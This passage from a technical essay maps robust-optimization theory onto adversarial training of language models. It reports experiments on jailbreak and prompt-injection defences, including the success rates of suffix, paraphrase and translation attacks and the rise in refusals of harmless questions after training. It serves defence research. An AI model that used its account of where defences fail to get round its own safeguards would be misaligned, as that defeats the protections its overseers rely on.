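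Whether the smaller margin is enough depends on how the deviations behave. If they are independent, average zero and stay within their ranges, Gorissen and colleagues show that the probability of breaking the constraint is at most $\exp(-\Omega^2/2)$. For $\Omega = 1$ that is 61%, a weak guarantee. The true probability can be much lower, and if each deviation is uniform, the total exceeds the margin of 2 only one time in 24. Raising $\Omega$ to 2 lowers the bound to 14%, but it also raises the margin to 4, at which the constraint never fails. So the ellipsoid gains little with four coefficients. It gains more with many, because the box's margin grows in proportion to the number of coefficients and the ellipsoid's only with the square root. With 100 such coefficients and a permitted failure rate of 1%, $\Omega$ is about 3.03, and the ellipsoid's margin is about 30, compared with 100 for the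 box.

The 29% in the example of the plane comes from the same formula. Ten deviations of 10 kg have a root sum of squares of 31.6 kg, and the fully loaded plane has 50 kg to spare, so $\Omega = 1.58$ and $\exp(-\Omega^2/2) = 0.29$. The faulty scale that makes all ten crates heavy together is exactly the case that the ellipsoid leaves out. Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet (2021), in *Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization*, prove a bound that doesn't need independence, but its exponent is smaller by a factor equal to the number of coefficients. For the ten crates it gives 88%. (Another common choice, the budgeted set, limits how many coefficients may deviate at once, and the next section takes it up.)

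Protection can also extend beyond the set. Gorissen and colleagues describe the common mistake of sizing a set so that it contains the true data with the desired probability. Suppose ten coefficients have independent normal deviations with variance 1. A sphere of radius 3.06 contains them only half the time, yet a constraint that holds throughout the sphere holds about 99.9% of the time, because most points outside the sphere lie in directions that don't violate the constraint. (They print a far smaller failure rate, $7\times10^{-21}$, but seem to have used the squared radius, 9.3, instead of the radius.) We can calculate how far this extra protection extends for a linear constraint but not for a neural network, though much of worst-case safety training relies on there being some.

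### Sets made from samples

A planner who can't state the ranges can sample instead. Scenario optimization replaces the set with $N$ random draws of the uncertain data and requires the decision to satisfy the constraint on every one of them. Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet give a sufficient number of draws when the constraint is convex in the decision:

$$N \;\ge\; 2L + \frac{2L}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2}{\varepsilon} + \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

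Here $L$ is the number of decision variables, which for a linear constraint is also the number of uncertain coefficients. With confidence $1-\delta$, the decision then fails on a new draw with probability at most $\varepsilon$. For a 5% failure rate and 99% confidence, 1,680 draws are enough for ten variables and 15,140 are enough for 100.

A language model's decision variables are its weights. For a model with eight billion weights, the formula would require more than a trillion attacks, and it wouldn't apply anyway because the loss isn't convex in the weights. Testing a finished model takes far fewer attacks. If the model withstands 90 fresh attacks from one source, we can be 99% confident that it fails on at most 5% of attacks from that source, since $0.95^{90}$ is just under 0.01.

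Both guarantees require independent draws and hold only for the distribution those draws came from. Ninety rewordings of one role-play are not independent, so they are closer to one draw than to ninety. Attackers also don't choose their attacks at random.

The planner can also build the list of scenarios by search. In what Gorissen and colleagues call the adversarial approach, the planner solves the problem for the nominal data alone, looks for the scenario that violates the solution most, adds it to the list and solves again. This often reaches the optimum in a few rounds. The training loop for language models looks much like this but lacks two safeguards. The planner keeps every scenario found so far, so an old weakness can't return, and it stops only when an exact search finds no violation.

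Data-driven sets make more use of structure. In *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014) use a statistical test to rule out distributions that fit independent past observations badly. The uncertainty set must then give the required probability of success under every remaining distribution. More observations rule out more distributions, so the set shrinks. When the constraint is concave in the uncertain data, this method generally gives less conservative decisions than scenario sampling with the same number of observations, and it works with samples too small for the scenario formula. *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2021) also uses past data, fitting ellipsoids to the errors around a central estimate.

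Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, try something similar for prompts. They point out that adversarially trained models may refuse a complex optimised attack and then answer the same request in another language or in the past tense. They attribute this to training that minimises the worst-case loss around a small fixed set of requests, which represents natural language poorly. They therefore use a diffusion language model, which learns the joint distribution of prompts and answers and so can generate prompts from a given answer. For each harmful answer, they sample 1,000 prompts that might lead to it and keep the 16 that work best against the model being trained, which gives 1,600 prompts for 100 harmful behaviours.

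They also prove that the average worst-case loss over the sampled prompts is within $2M\varepsilon$ of the true one if two conditions hold. The loss must never exceed $M$ in absolute value, and the sampled prompts must differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation (the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event), averaged over harmful answers. The bound is correct but hard to use. Estimating $\varepsilon$ requires the true distribution of harmful prompts, which nobody has. The training loss contains logarithms of probabilities, so it has no natural upper limit. Keeping 16 prompts out of 1,000 also changes the distribution, so the bound no longer applies to the prompts that the model trains on.

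### The sets used in language-model training

| Set | A point in the set | Is it real text? | Is a paraphrase inside? | Is a translation inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | A prompt on the list | Yes | If listed | If listed |
| Bounded edits | The request with a few tokens added or changed | Yes, though often gibberish | Only if it changes few tokens | Almost never |
| Ball around word embeddings | The request's word vectors, each slightly shifted | Almost never | No | No |
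| Perturbed activations | An internal state of the model, slightly shifted | Usually unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Discrete and continuous mixture | A paraphrase with its word vectors slightly shifted | Only where the shift is zero | If the paraphraser can produce it | Not with an English paraphraser |

A fixed list of attack prompts is a finite scenario set. The developer can find the exact worst case in the set by running every prompt, but the set doesn't include new prompts that people write later.

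Bounded edits give a much larger, clearly defined set, such as every sequence of twenty tokens an attacker could append. The certificates for text in the previous section cover sets of this kind. Training on such a set can also protect against some attacks outside it. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and practical evidence that training on suffixes of one length defends against quadratically longer ones, though this protection is still limited to suffixes.

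The unit used to measure edits also matters. A single misspelling changes very few characters, but it can break a word into unfamiliar tokens and greatly change the model's internal representation of the text. For this reason, *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026), which studies noisy inputs rather than jailbreaks, supplements the usual ball with two discrete sets, one of character edits and one of variants written by a language model.

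The trouble with bounded edits is the cost of searching them. In the 2024 algorithm by Mazeika and colleagues, finding one suffix took 2,565 forward passes through the model and five backward passes. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced that search the same year with one that took ten of each. Their method, continuous adversarial training, lets the attacker shift the embedding $E(v_i)$ of each token in the request, which is the vector that stands for the token inside the model:

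$$\mathcal{U}(x) = \{\,E(v_1)+\delta_1,\dots,E(v_n)+\delta_n \;:\; \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i\,\}$$

The search follows the gradient because random shifts of this size would have little effect. Cohen and colleagues explain that in a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one that raises the loss.

The radius $\epsilon$ was only 0.05 to 0.1 times the average length of an embedding. Two embeddings of equal length are within 0.1 lengths of each other only if the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.995. Embeddings of unrelated tokens are roughly at right angles, which puts them about 1.4 lengths apart. So the original request is usually the only real text in the ball. A paraphrase with a different number of tokens is outside by definition, and one with the same number is outside because its tokens are too far from the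 original ones.

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper. Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed it in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), where they observe that the word embeddings are just the first of a model's internal states. Their attack was untargeted, meaning that it did not aim at a particular harmful output. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues developed a targeted version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a precise recipe. With $h(x)$ for the internal state, $y$ for the harmful answer and $\tilde y$ for the safe one, it solves

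$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\|_2 < 6} \; L_\theta(h(x)+\delta,\,\tilde y) - L_\theta(h(x)+\delta,\,y)$$

where $L_\theta$ is low when the model is likely to give that answer. The attacker gets sixteen gradient steps to make the safe answer less likely and the harmful one more likely, and acts on the embeddings and on layers 8, 16 and 24.

If a model represents the meaning of a request by layer 16, the request and its French translation may have similar internal states there. A modest ball around those states could then contain both, which is an advantage over the ball around the embeddings. But one would have to measure the distances in the particular model. A radius of 6 doesn't correspond to any particular change in the text, and many states in the ball may not correspond to any prompt.

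### MixAT: a ball around each paraphrase

*MIXAT* (2025) combines text and vectors. Its method, MixAT, takes a harmful request $x$, draws a paraphrase from a set $\mathcal{R}(x)$ that uses forty persuasive strategies, and then searches a small ball around the embeddings of that paraphrase:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{MixAT}}(x) = \{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\; \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

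By default, half the training batches start from a paraphrase and half from the original request. A variant called DualAT instead uses the union of the two sets, so it trains on unshifted paraphrases and on the ball around the original request, but never on a ball around a paraphrase.

The experiments with Zephyr-7B, a small open model, compare these choices directly. The figures are attack success rates in per cent. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of seven tests broke it, namely asking plainly and six kinds of attack:

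| Training set | Persuasive paraphrases | Repeated rewriting by another model | Searched suffixes | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 |
| Ball around the request only | 25.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 |
| Union (DualAT) | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| Ball around each paraphrase (MixAT) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

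Training on paraphrases helped against rewriting and much less against suffixes. Training on the ball showed roughly the reverse pattern. Each set gave some protection against attacks outside it, but mostly against attacks similar to those it contained. The last column was high for both sets because an attacker needs only one method that works.

*MIXAT* reports that the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded was below 20%, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences. This holds for most of the models tested, including Qwen2.5-14B (15%) and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model (7.5%), but the rate for Llama-3-8B was 25%. An earlier Llama-3-8B model, trained with latent adversarial training and released by its developers, had a rate of 40%, although retraining with the public code gave a worse rate of 67.5%. Adding some suffixes found by search to the training mix lowered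 MixAT's rate to 7.5% on Zephyr and 15% on Llama-3-8B, at about eight times the cost.

These results come from testing 40 harmful requests with *MIXAT*'s own attack suite (a later section covers tests with other attacks). Six successes out of 40 is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 30%. The large gap between MixAT and training on the ball alone is unlikely to be chance. MixAT and DualAT differ by only three requests on Zephyr, though a similar gap appeared on Llama-3-8B, where the rates were 25% and 37.5%.

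The protected models also refused more of the harmless questions in XSTest. Compliance fell from 98.8% to 74.0% for Zephyr and from 98.0% to 40.0% for Llama-3-8B. When Zephyr was trained on the ball alone, its compliance was even lower, at 50.0%.

Using fresh attacks made a large difference. When the researchers instead generated all the attacks in advance against the untrained model, the rate at which at least one attack succeeded doubled on both Zephyr and Llama-3-8B, reaching 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. The model can learn a set of attacks that is computed only once, because the set never changes.

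Training Zephyr cost an estimated $11 with MixAT, $20 with continuous adversarial training and $192 with Mazeika and colleagues' suffix search. By these estimates, continuous training costs about a tenth as much as suffix search, although Xhonneux and colleagues had counted 299 times less computation for it.

### Does protection in embedding space carry over to text?

Training on the ball helps against text attacks, which is surprising if the ball contains no text except the original request. Fu and Wang applied continuous adversarial training to six models and attacked each with six text-based methods. The attack success rate fell in 35 of the 36 combinations. On Vicuna-7B, it fell from 84.6% to 12.6% for searched suffixes and from 64.4% to 7.8% for rewriting by another model, averaged over five attempts.

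Fu and Wang also offer a theory. They study a linear transformer, a simplified language model, that learns to solve linear regression problems from examples in its prompt. The attacker changes the last $M$ of $N$ examples, each by a distance of at most $\rho$, while training perturbs the embeddings within a radius $\epsilon$. They prove that the expected error under attack is at most

$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

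where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its inputs in different directions. For a fixed matrix, a larger $\epsilon$ gives a smaller bound. They conclude that this explains why embedding perturbations protect against attacks in the input.

It explains less than that, partly because the matrix is itself a product of training and may change with $\epsilon$, and because the constant at the end doesn't shrink. More importantly, the theorem assumes that inputs are vectors of real numbers, which an attacker can change slightly. A small change in the input then causes a small change in the embedding, so a large enough ball contains the attacks. In a language model, the smallest possible change is a different token, which moves the embedding well outside the ball.

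The experiments in *MIXAT* suggest that the protection from continuous adversarial training carries over to attacks that add text to a harmful request, but not to attacks that reword it. On Llama-3-8B, this training cut the success rate of suffixes found by search from 47.5% to 7.5%, and that of jailbreaks written by people from 82.5% to 5.0%. The success rate of one attack that rewrites the request stayed at 47.5%, and that of another went from 67.5% to 70.0%. Suffixes and most hand-written jailbreaks leave the harmful request in the prompt, so a model that has learned to recognise it under small distortions can still do so. When the request itself is reworded, the model may no longer recognise it.

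That doesn't fit Fu and Wang's results, in which rewriting attacks became much weaker too. This may be because their models had become less willing or less able to answer anything. After training, Mistral-7B resisted nearly every attack, but a judge preferred its answers to those of an older reference model on only 16% of ordinary questions, down from 91%.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against using embedding attacks in training. It comes from a neighbouring problem, prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack a model working for an honest user. Training Llama-3.1-8B on simple text injections reduced attack success from 98.1% to 1.8%. Six versions that added optimised embeddings to the injections all did worse, with attack success between 2.2% and 7.0%, and the one that lost the most ability fell from 46.7% to 25.9% on a test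 of knowledge. The attack test used fixed injections, which simple training already handles well, so it couldn't reveal an advantage against attackers who adapt. But *SecPO* also reports large gains against adaptive attackers from searching for injections in text, with up to 240 attempts for each training example. As that kind of search becomes more practical, the main argument for the ball, that it needs little compute, becomes weaker.

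Enlarging the ball doesn't solve the problem. To turn any token into any other, $\epsilon$ would have to be about 1.4 times the length of an embedding, or 14 to 28 times the values that Xhonneux and colleagues used. The ball around a harmful request would then contain every prompt with the same number of tokens, including the harmless ones, and the adversarial loss would train the model to refuse them all. Distance between embeddings is as poor a guide to harm as the number of changed tokens, because no single radius can include a translation of the request and exclude a harmless question that differs from it by one word.

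Hu and colleagues nevertheless set the radius to infinity, to have one fewer setting to tune. Their set formally contains every prompt of the right length, but the attacker can take only a few gradient steps, so the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. In practice, the number of steps determines which attacks the model learns to resist.

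## The price of robustness and why it depends on who causes the deviations

A cap on search steps limits the attacker only as a side effect. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2001) introduced a limit for planning problems that is part of the uncertainty set itself. Any of the uncertain numbers may deviate, but only so many at once. Bertsimas and Sim wanted to reduce the price of robustness, which is the performance a decision-maker gives up for protection, relative to the nominal problem. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) counts such budgeted sets among the most popular in the field. In one of Bertsimas and Sim's main examples the price is under 2%, but that figure assumes that the deviations are accidental.

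### The budget

The budget $\Gamma$ is the number of coefficients that may take their worst values at the same time. The plane with ten crates has 50 kg to spare if the labels are right, and each crate may weigh up to 10 kg more than its label says. With $\Gamma = 5$, the heaviest possible load is 1,050 kg, which is the plane's limit, so the loader can take all ten crates. With $\Gamma = 6$, it is 1,060 kg, so the loader has to leave one crate behind.

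As before, let coefficient $i$ have the nominal value $\bar a_i$ and the largest deviation $d_i$. The protected constraint is

$$\sum_i \bar a_i x_i + \beta(x,\Gamma) \le b, \qquad \beta(x,\Gamma) = \max_{z}\Big\{\sum_i d_i|x_i|z_i \;:\; \sum_i z_i \le \Gamma,\; 0 \le z_i \le 1\Big\}$$

The margin $\beta$ is the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest terms $d_i|x_i|$. Setting $\Gamma = 0$ gives the nominal problem, and setting $\Gamma$ to the number of uncertain coefficients gives the problem with box uncertainty. The budget $\Gamma$ need not be a whole number. If $\Gamma = 2.5$, two coefficients can go to their limits and a third can go halfway.

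A solver can't use the constraint in this form, because it has a maximum inside it. Writing out every combination is hopeless too, since there are more than $10^{38}$ ways to pick 34 coefficients out of 200. Bertsimas and Sim used linear-programming duality, the theorem that a linear maximisation problem with a finite optimum has a partner minimisation problem with the same optimal value. The partner here is

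$$\min_{\lambda,\,p}\; \Gamma\lambda + \sum_i p_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lambda + p_i \ge d_i|x_i|,\quad \lambda \ge 0,\; p_i \ge 0$$

Suppose the four terms $d_i|x_i|$ are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and $\Gamma = 2$. The maximum is $4+3=7$. In the partner problem, $\lambda = 2$ requires $p = (2,1,0,0)$, and the total is $2\cdot 2 + 3 = 7$ again.

Any $\lambda$ and $p$ that meet the conditions give a total at least as large as the true margin. The solver therefore doesn't have to find the minimum. It only needs some $\lambda$ and $p$ for which

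$$\sum_i \bar a_i x_i + \Gamma\lambda + \sum_i p_i \le b$$

The budget version is linear once two linear inequalities replace each $|x_i|$, so a planner can solve it with the same kind of software as the nominal problem. The ellipsoid's margin contains a square root, which makes problems with yes-or-no decisions much harder to solve.

The variable $\lambda$ also helps determine how much is lost by adding protection. Bertsimas and Sim show that, for a linear problem with a unique solution, a small increase in $\Gamma$ lowers the best attainable value at the rate $\lambda q$, where $q$ is how much one more unit of $b$ would raise that value.

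### What the budget guarantees

The budget comes with a deterministic guarantee and a probabilistic one. The deterministic guarantee is that the constraint holds whenever at most $\Gamma$ coefficients deviate within their ranges. This follows directly from the definition of $\beta$.

The probabilistic guarantee covers the case in which all $n$ uncertain coefficients deviate. If the deviations are independent and symmetric around zero, then

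$$\Pr(\text{constraint fails}) \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\Gamma^2}{2n}\right)$$

To prove this, let $\eta_i$ be the deviation of coefficient $i$ divided by the largest possible deviation of that coefficient, so $\eta_i$ lies between $-1$ and $1$.

1. The constraint can fail only if the deviations use up the whole margin. Comparing each term with the smallest one that the margin covers shows that failure requires $\sum_i \gamma_i\eta_i \ge \Gamma$, for some weights $\gamma_i$ between 0 and 1.
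2. By Markov's inequality, for any $\theta > 0$, the probability of this is at most $e^{-\theta\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\prod_i e^{\theta\gamma_i\eta_i}\big]$.
3. Because the deviations are **independent**, the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations.
4. Because each deviation is symmetric, the odd powers in the series for $e^{\theta\gamma_i\eta_i}$ average to zero. Each factor is then at most $e^{\theta^2/2}$.
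5. The bound is now $\exp(n\theta^2/2 - \theta\Gamma)$, which is smallest at $\theta = \Gamma/n$.

The proof uses independence only in step 3. Independence makes large deviations in one direction rare, because many separate accidents would have to happen to go in the same direction.

Bertsimas and Sim also prove a sharper bound, approximately $1-\Phi\big((\Gamma-1)/\sqrt n\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For 200 coefficients and a failure rate below 1%, it lowers the required budget from 42.9 to 33.9. The required share of the coefficients falls quickly as their number grows:

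| Independent uncertain coefficients | Budget needed for a failure rate below 1% | Share of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% |

The first row is easy to check. If five independent coefficients are each equally likely to be at either end of their range, all five are at the bad end one time in 32, or about 3%. No budget below 5 covers that case, so partial protection can't guarantee a failure rate below 1%.

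### A cheap case and an expensive one

Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on a knapsack problem that resembles the loader's. It has 200 items, with nominal weights from 20 to 29 and values from 16 to 77, and a total weight limit of 4,000. Each true weight can differ from the nominal one by up to 10%. An old desktop computer solved each protected version in 0.05 to 50 seconds.

| Budget $\Gamma$ | Bound on the probability of overloading | Value of the cargo | Price of robustness |
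|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5,592 | 0% |
| 14.1 | 17.6% | 5,557 | 0.63% |
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.09% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 48.1 | 0.04% | 5,481 | 1.98% |
| 82.0 | 0.0000005% | 5,408 | 3.29% |
| 116.0 | about $2\times10^{-16}$ | 5,342 | 4.47% |
| Full protection | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Partial protection looks attractive. A planner who accepts a 0.57% chance of overloading gives up 1.54% of the value, compared with 5.5% for certainty. The loss grows almost linearly, by about 0.04 percentage points for each extra weight in the budget. Between $\Gamma = 25.5$ and $\Gamma = 48.1$, it less than doubles, while the bound on the chance of overloading shrinks by a factor of nearly 100.

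In PILOT4, a real planning problem from the public test library NETLIB, protection against uncertainty noticeably worsened the objective even when some risk of failure was allowed. Bertsimas and Sim thought that coefficients such as 717.562256 looked unnecessarily precise, so they let such coefficients vary by up to 2%. Full protection worsened the objective by 7.11%. Allowing each constraint a failure probability of up to 2.3% still worsened it by 6.90%, and allowing up to 16% worsened it by 6.51%. Even when the limit was 50%, the objective was 3.68% worse. They attribute this to the small number of uncertain coefficients in each constraint, which is never more than 29. In 21 of the constraints, only one coefficient is uncertain, so its error can't be cancelled by others.

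The price of robustness in PILOT4 is also measured against a nominal plan that is too fragile to use. Stanford's *Lecture 18* (2025) considers errors of up to 0.1% in the coefficients of one constraint. In the worst case, the nominal plan misses the required amount by more than four times that amount. With random errors of the same size, it violated the constraint in about half of 1,000 simulations. Other problems are fragile too. *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization* (Roos and den Hertog, 2018) cites an earlier study of 90 NETLIB problems in which 27 nominal solutions severely violated some constraint when the data could be off by 1%. Protecting against those errors sometimes raised costs by as much as 10%.

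### When the deviations are coordinated

Suppose that 200 packed items have equal deviations and the planner has chosen $\Gamma = 33.9$, for a failure rate below 1%. Suppose also that, with a probability of about 15%, every item is as light as possible. Otherwise, 35 items picked at random are as heavy as possible, and the rest have their nominal weights. Each item is then too heavy about 15% of the time and too light about 15% of the time. Its error is symmetric around zero, as the theorem requires, and someone who checked the items one at a time would find nothing wrong. But 35 heavy items exceed the margin, so a plan that uses the full capacity is overloaded about 85% of the time.

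Without independence, step 3 of the proof fails. Hölder's inequality still bounds the expectation of the product, but with $n^2$ in place of $n$, so the final bound becomes $\exp(-\Gamma^2/2n^2)$. The general result of Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet gives the same bound for a budgeted set. With $n = 200$ and $\Gamma = 33.9$, it is about 99%, which is too weak to be useful.

*Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2009) measures this kind of damage by the correlation gap, which is the expected cost under the worst joint distribution divided by the expected cost under independence. Both distributions give each uncertain quantity the same probabilities. If the gap is small for every decision, a planner who wrongly assumes independence loses little, but for some cost functions the gap is exponentially large. In the example above it is at least 85, because the independent failure rate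 is below 1%.

If the planner knows how the errors depend on one another, the set can take this into account. Goldberg, Poss and Shtern (2025), in *Smooth Uncertainty Sets*, limit how far related quantities may differ, such as the delays on neighbouring stretches of road. Bertsimas and Sim had a simpler model, in which a few independent sources $\eta_k$ move all the coefficients:

$$a_i = \bar a_i + \sum_{k \in K} g_{ki}\,\eta_k$$

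Here $g_{ki}$ is the effect of source $k$ on coefficient $i$, and the budget limits how many sources deviate. The probability bound has the same form as before, with the number of sources $|K|$ replacing the number of coefficients. The first row of the earlier table therefore applies to a cargo of 200 items weighed on five faulty scales, and only full protection brings the failure rate below 1%. With one scale that is equally likely to err fully in either direction, a budget below 1 leaves a fully used capacity overloaded half the time.

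Their portfolio experiment shows how much a plan can depend on the assumption that deviations are independent. An investor chooses among 150 stocks, and those with higher expected returns are riskier. With $\Gamma$ between about 17 and 41, the protected portfolio spreads the money over all the stocks. At $\Gamma = 40$ its expected return was 16.8%, and the worst result in 10,000 simulations with independent returns was 12.5%. At larger values of $\Gamma$, the solution abruptly puts everything into the single safest stock, which has an expected return of 15.0%. If all the stocks do as badly as they can together, that stock returns 12.7% and the diversified portfolio returns about 1.4%.

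### An attacker loads the dice

A single attacker is at most one source in this model, but is worse than a faulty scale because the attacker chooses both the direction of the error and the pattern $g$. With a faulty scale, chance determines whether it reads high or low, and $g$ is fixed in advance.

Suppose the cargo and its margin exactly use up the knapsack's capacity when $\Gamma = 36.8$. An attacker who can tamper with 36 weights can't overload it, even if they have read the plan, know $\Gamma$ and pick the heaviest items, because the deterministic guarantee already allows for the worst choice. An attacker who can raise the weights of the 37 heaviest items to their limits overloads it every time. If the attacker can reach every item, the cargo ends up about 7% to 8% too heavy. The 0.57% bound is still correct for accidental errors, but it doesn't apply to deliberate tampering.

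The bound requires errors that are independent and average zero. Accidental errors cancel because nobody is pushing them in one direction. If 200 saboteurs who have never met each make one item as heavy as possible, their actions are statistically independent, but the errors no longer average zero, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Against an attacker, the planner should ignore the probabilities in the knapsack table and use only the budget and the price of robustness. Protecting against 82 altered weights lowers the optimal value by 3.29%, and protecting against 116 lowers it by 4.47%. A small further reduction in value no longer cuts the risk a hundredfold, as it could when the deviations were random. Each additional altered weight the plan protects against lowers the value by about another 0.04 percentage points, and the planner has to decide how many weights the attacker can reach.

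### What carries over to jailbreaks

The formula $\exp(-\Gamma^2/2n)$ doesn't apply to a language model, even when the errors are accidental, because the effects of changing several words don't add up the way weights do. But the difference between a guarantee about every attack of limited size and a guarantee about most attacks still applies.

Erase-and-check, described earlier, gives a deterministic guarantee against up to $d$ added tokens. The guarantee holds even if the attacker chose those tokens jointly or knew about the defence. Chen and colleagues' certificates work the same way for changed tokens. Neither guarantee covers attacks beyond its token limit, and a longer addition may succeed every time.

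Training relies more heavily on protection against deviations outside the uncertainty set. A linear constraint has this protection because most points outside a sphere lie in harmless directions. But an attacker searches for the harmful directions, however few there are, rather than choosing points at random.

Some independence remains because the defender creates it. A smoothing defence randomly changes many copies of a prompt, and the attacker can't correlate those changes, so the usual formulas for averaging independent votes are valid. The attacker can still choose a prompt for which each copy is likely to fail, which is why the refusal probability $\alpha$ was the weak point in the voting bound.

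Brown and Cox (2011) reach a similar conclusion about physical security in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They accept ordinary risk assessment for earthquakes and tornadoes but not for attackers, who can do research before they act. In their example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. An attacker with no further information picks B, so the defender should put everything into defending against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that they learn it won't and switch to A. A defender who relies on the original probabilities, though they are accurate, then defends only against B and saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence would save 576,000.

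A person attacking a chatbot can easily do this kind of research by trying a prompt and reading the reply. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization over the set of probabilities consistent with what the attacker might know. Bertsimas and colleagues likewise write in their survey that protection over a set may be the only reasonable approach when the uncertainty isn't random. The best allocation of effort also changes. *Nature plays with dice* finds that a defender facing chance should concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect, while a defender facing an adversary should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

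### Where probabilities are still fair

Many harmful prompts come from people who aren't trying to defeat the model. They misspell words, ask dangerous questions out of curiosity, or paste in an old jailbreak and give up when it fails. Their prompts don't depend on the model's weaknesses, so a developer can sample them and estimate a failure rate. The estimate will hold as long as people keep behaving the same way.

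Even here, the number of independent sources may be much smaller than the number of prompts. If 10,000 people paste one of three published jailbreaks, the developer has learned about three jailbreaks. If a bug in a popular app adds the same stray text to every request, that is also one source, although nobody intended it.

Real traffic contains both kinds of user. *Hybrid Defensive Resource Allocations in the Face of a Partially Strategic Attacker* models such a mixture for homeland security. The probabilities for a non-strategic attacker are inputs to the model, while those for a strategic attacker depend on the defence. In the same spirit, if a share $s$ of harmful requests comes from people who search for the worst case, the expected loss is

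$$(1-s)\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[L(\theta,Z)] + s\max_{z\in\mathcal{U}}L(\theta,z)$$

Suppose the model fails on 0.1% of ordinary harmful requests, 1% of requests come from searchers, and searchers always succeed in the end. The overall failure rate is about 1.1%, and searchers account for 91% of the failures. Halving the failure rate on ordinary requests would reduce the overall rate by less than 5%. On a test set of only ordinary requests, the model would still appear 99.9% safe.

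The level of certainty required also depends on how harmful a failure would be. *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2025) recommends probabilistic guarantees for softer constraints, and uncertainty sets that contain every possible value for constraints that must never fail. A developer could accept a measured rate of rude replies and still want a deterministic guarantee that the model won't help with weapons. The model would then refuse harmless requests mainly on the subjects where a failure would be worst.

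### Attackers have budgets too

This argument can overstate the power of attackers, because real ones have limited time, money and skill, and these limits act as a budget. If an attacker can change only 36 weights, then $\Gamma = 36$ gives complete protection, and preparing for 200 would be a waste. Making attacks more laborious can also help, even without a guarantee, because some people will give up. Brown and Cox point out that defenders can reduce a threat by making an attack look less worthwhile, which has no counterpart in protection against earthquakes.

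It is hard to translate time and skill into a set of prompts, because an afternoon's work doesn't correspond to any particular number of changed tokens. A smaller budget also doesn't necessarily make an attack much less successful. Chen and colleagues' attack on a filtered model still succeeded on most requests with a fifth of the search steps. In another example from Brown and Cox, an attacker waits until the chance of success is high enough, so the success rate also depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait.

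The relevant budget is also the most that anyone will spend searching for a jailbreak, rather than what a typical attacker would spend. Once one capable person finds and publishes a jailbreak, everyone else can use it with almost no effort. The developer also has to plan for people who build on each other's work.

Limiting an attacker's total effort may not make any single request safer. Roos and den Hertog explain that robust optimization normally protects each constraint separately. If a budget covers many constraints and each has only one uncertain number, the budget has no effect, because each constraint is protected as if the whole budget could be used against it. Someone with time to break one refusal out of 1,000 can choose which, so all 1,000 need protection. The limit does reduce the total damage. Roos and den Hertog's alternative limits the expected sum of the violations instead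 of forbidding each one. On some NETLIB problems, it prevented more than half of the violation while worsening the objective by 0.1%, compared with over 4% for full protection. This approach helps if many small failures are tolerable, but it helps little if the one request the attacker chooses can do catastrophic harm.

A budget is more dependable when the defender enforces it instead of guessing it. A shipper who seals all but 36 of the packages can set $\Gamma = 36$ and rule out overloading by tampering, while giving up about 1.5% of the cargo's value. A maximum prompt length limits how many tokens anyone can add. A cap on attempts limits how long someone can search from one account, but not how many accounts they can open.

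## Ambiguity sets: protecting against a range of attack distributions

An uncertainty set describes what a single attack may look like, but not how often each kind of attack occurs. A developer who can tolerate a 2% failure rate wants to know whether the rate will stay near 2% when the mix of attacks changes. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) addresses this by guarding against the worst attack distribution in an ambiguity set.

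Suppose a developer has sorted a log of harmful requests by type. Plain requests make up 90% of the log, and the model wrongly answers 1% of them. Role-plays make up the other 10%, and the model fails on 10% of those. The log contains no requests translated into a rare language, but the model would fail on 80% of them. The nominal failure rate is

$$0.90\times1\% + 0.10\times10\% + 0\times80\% = 1.9\%$$

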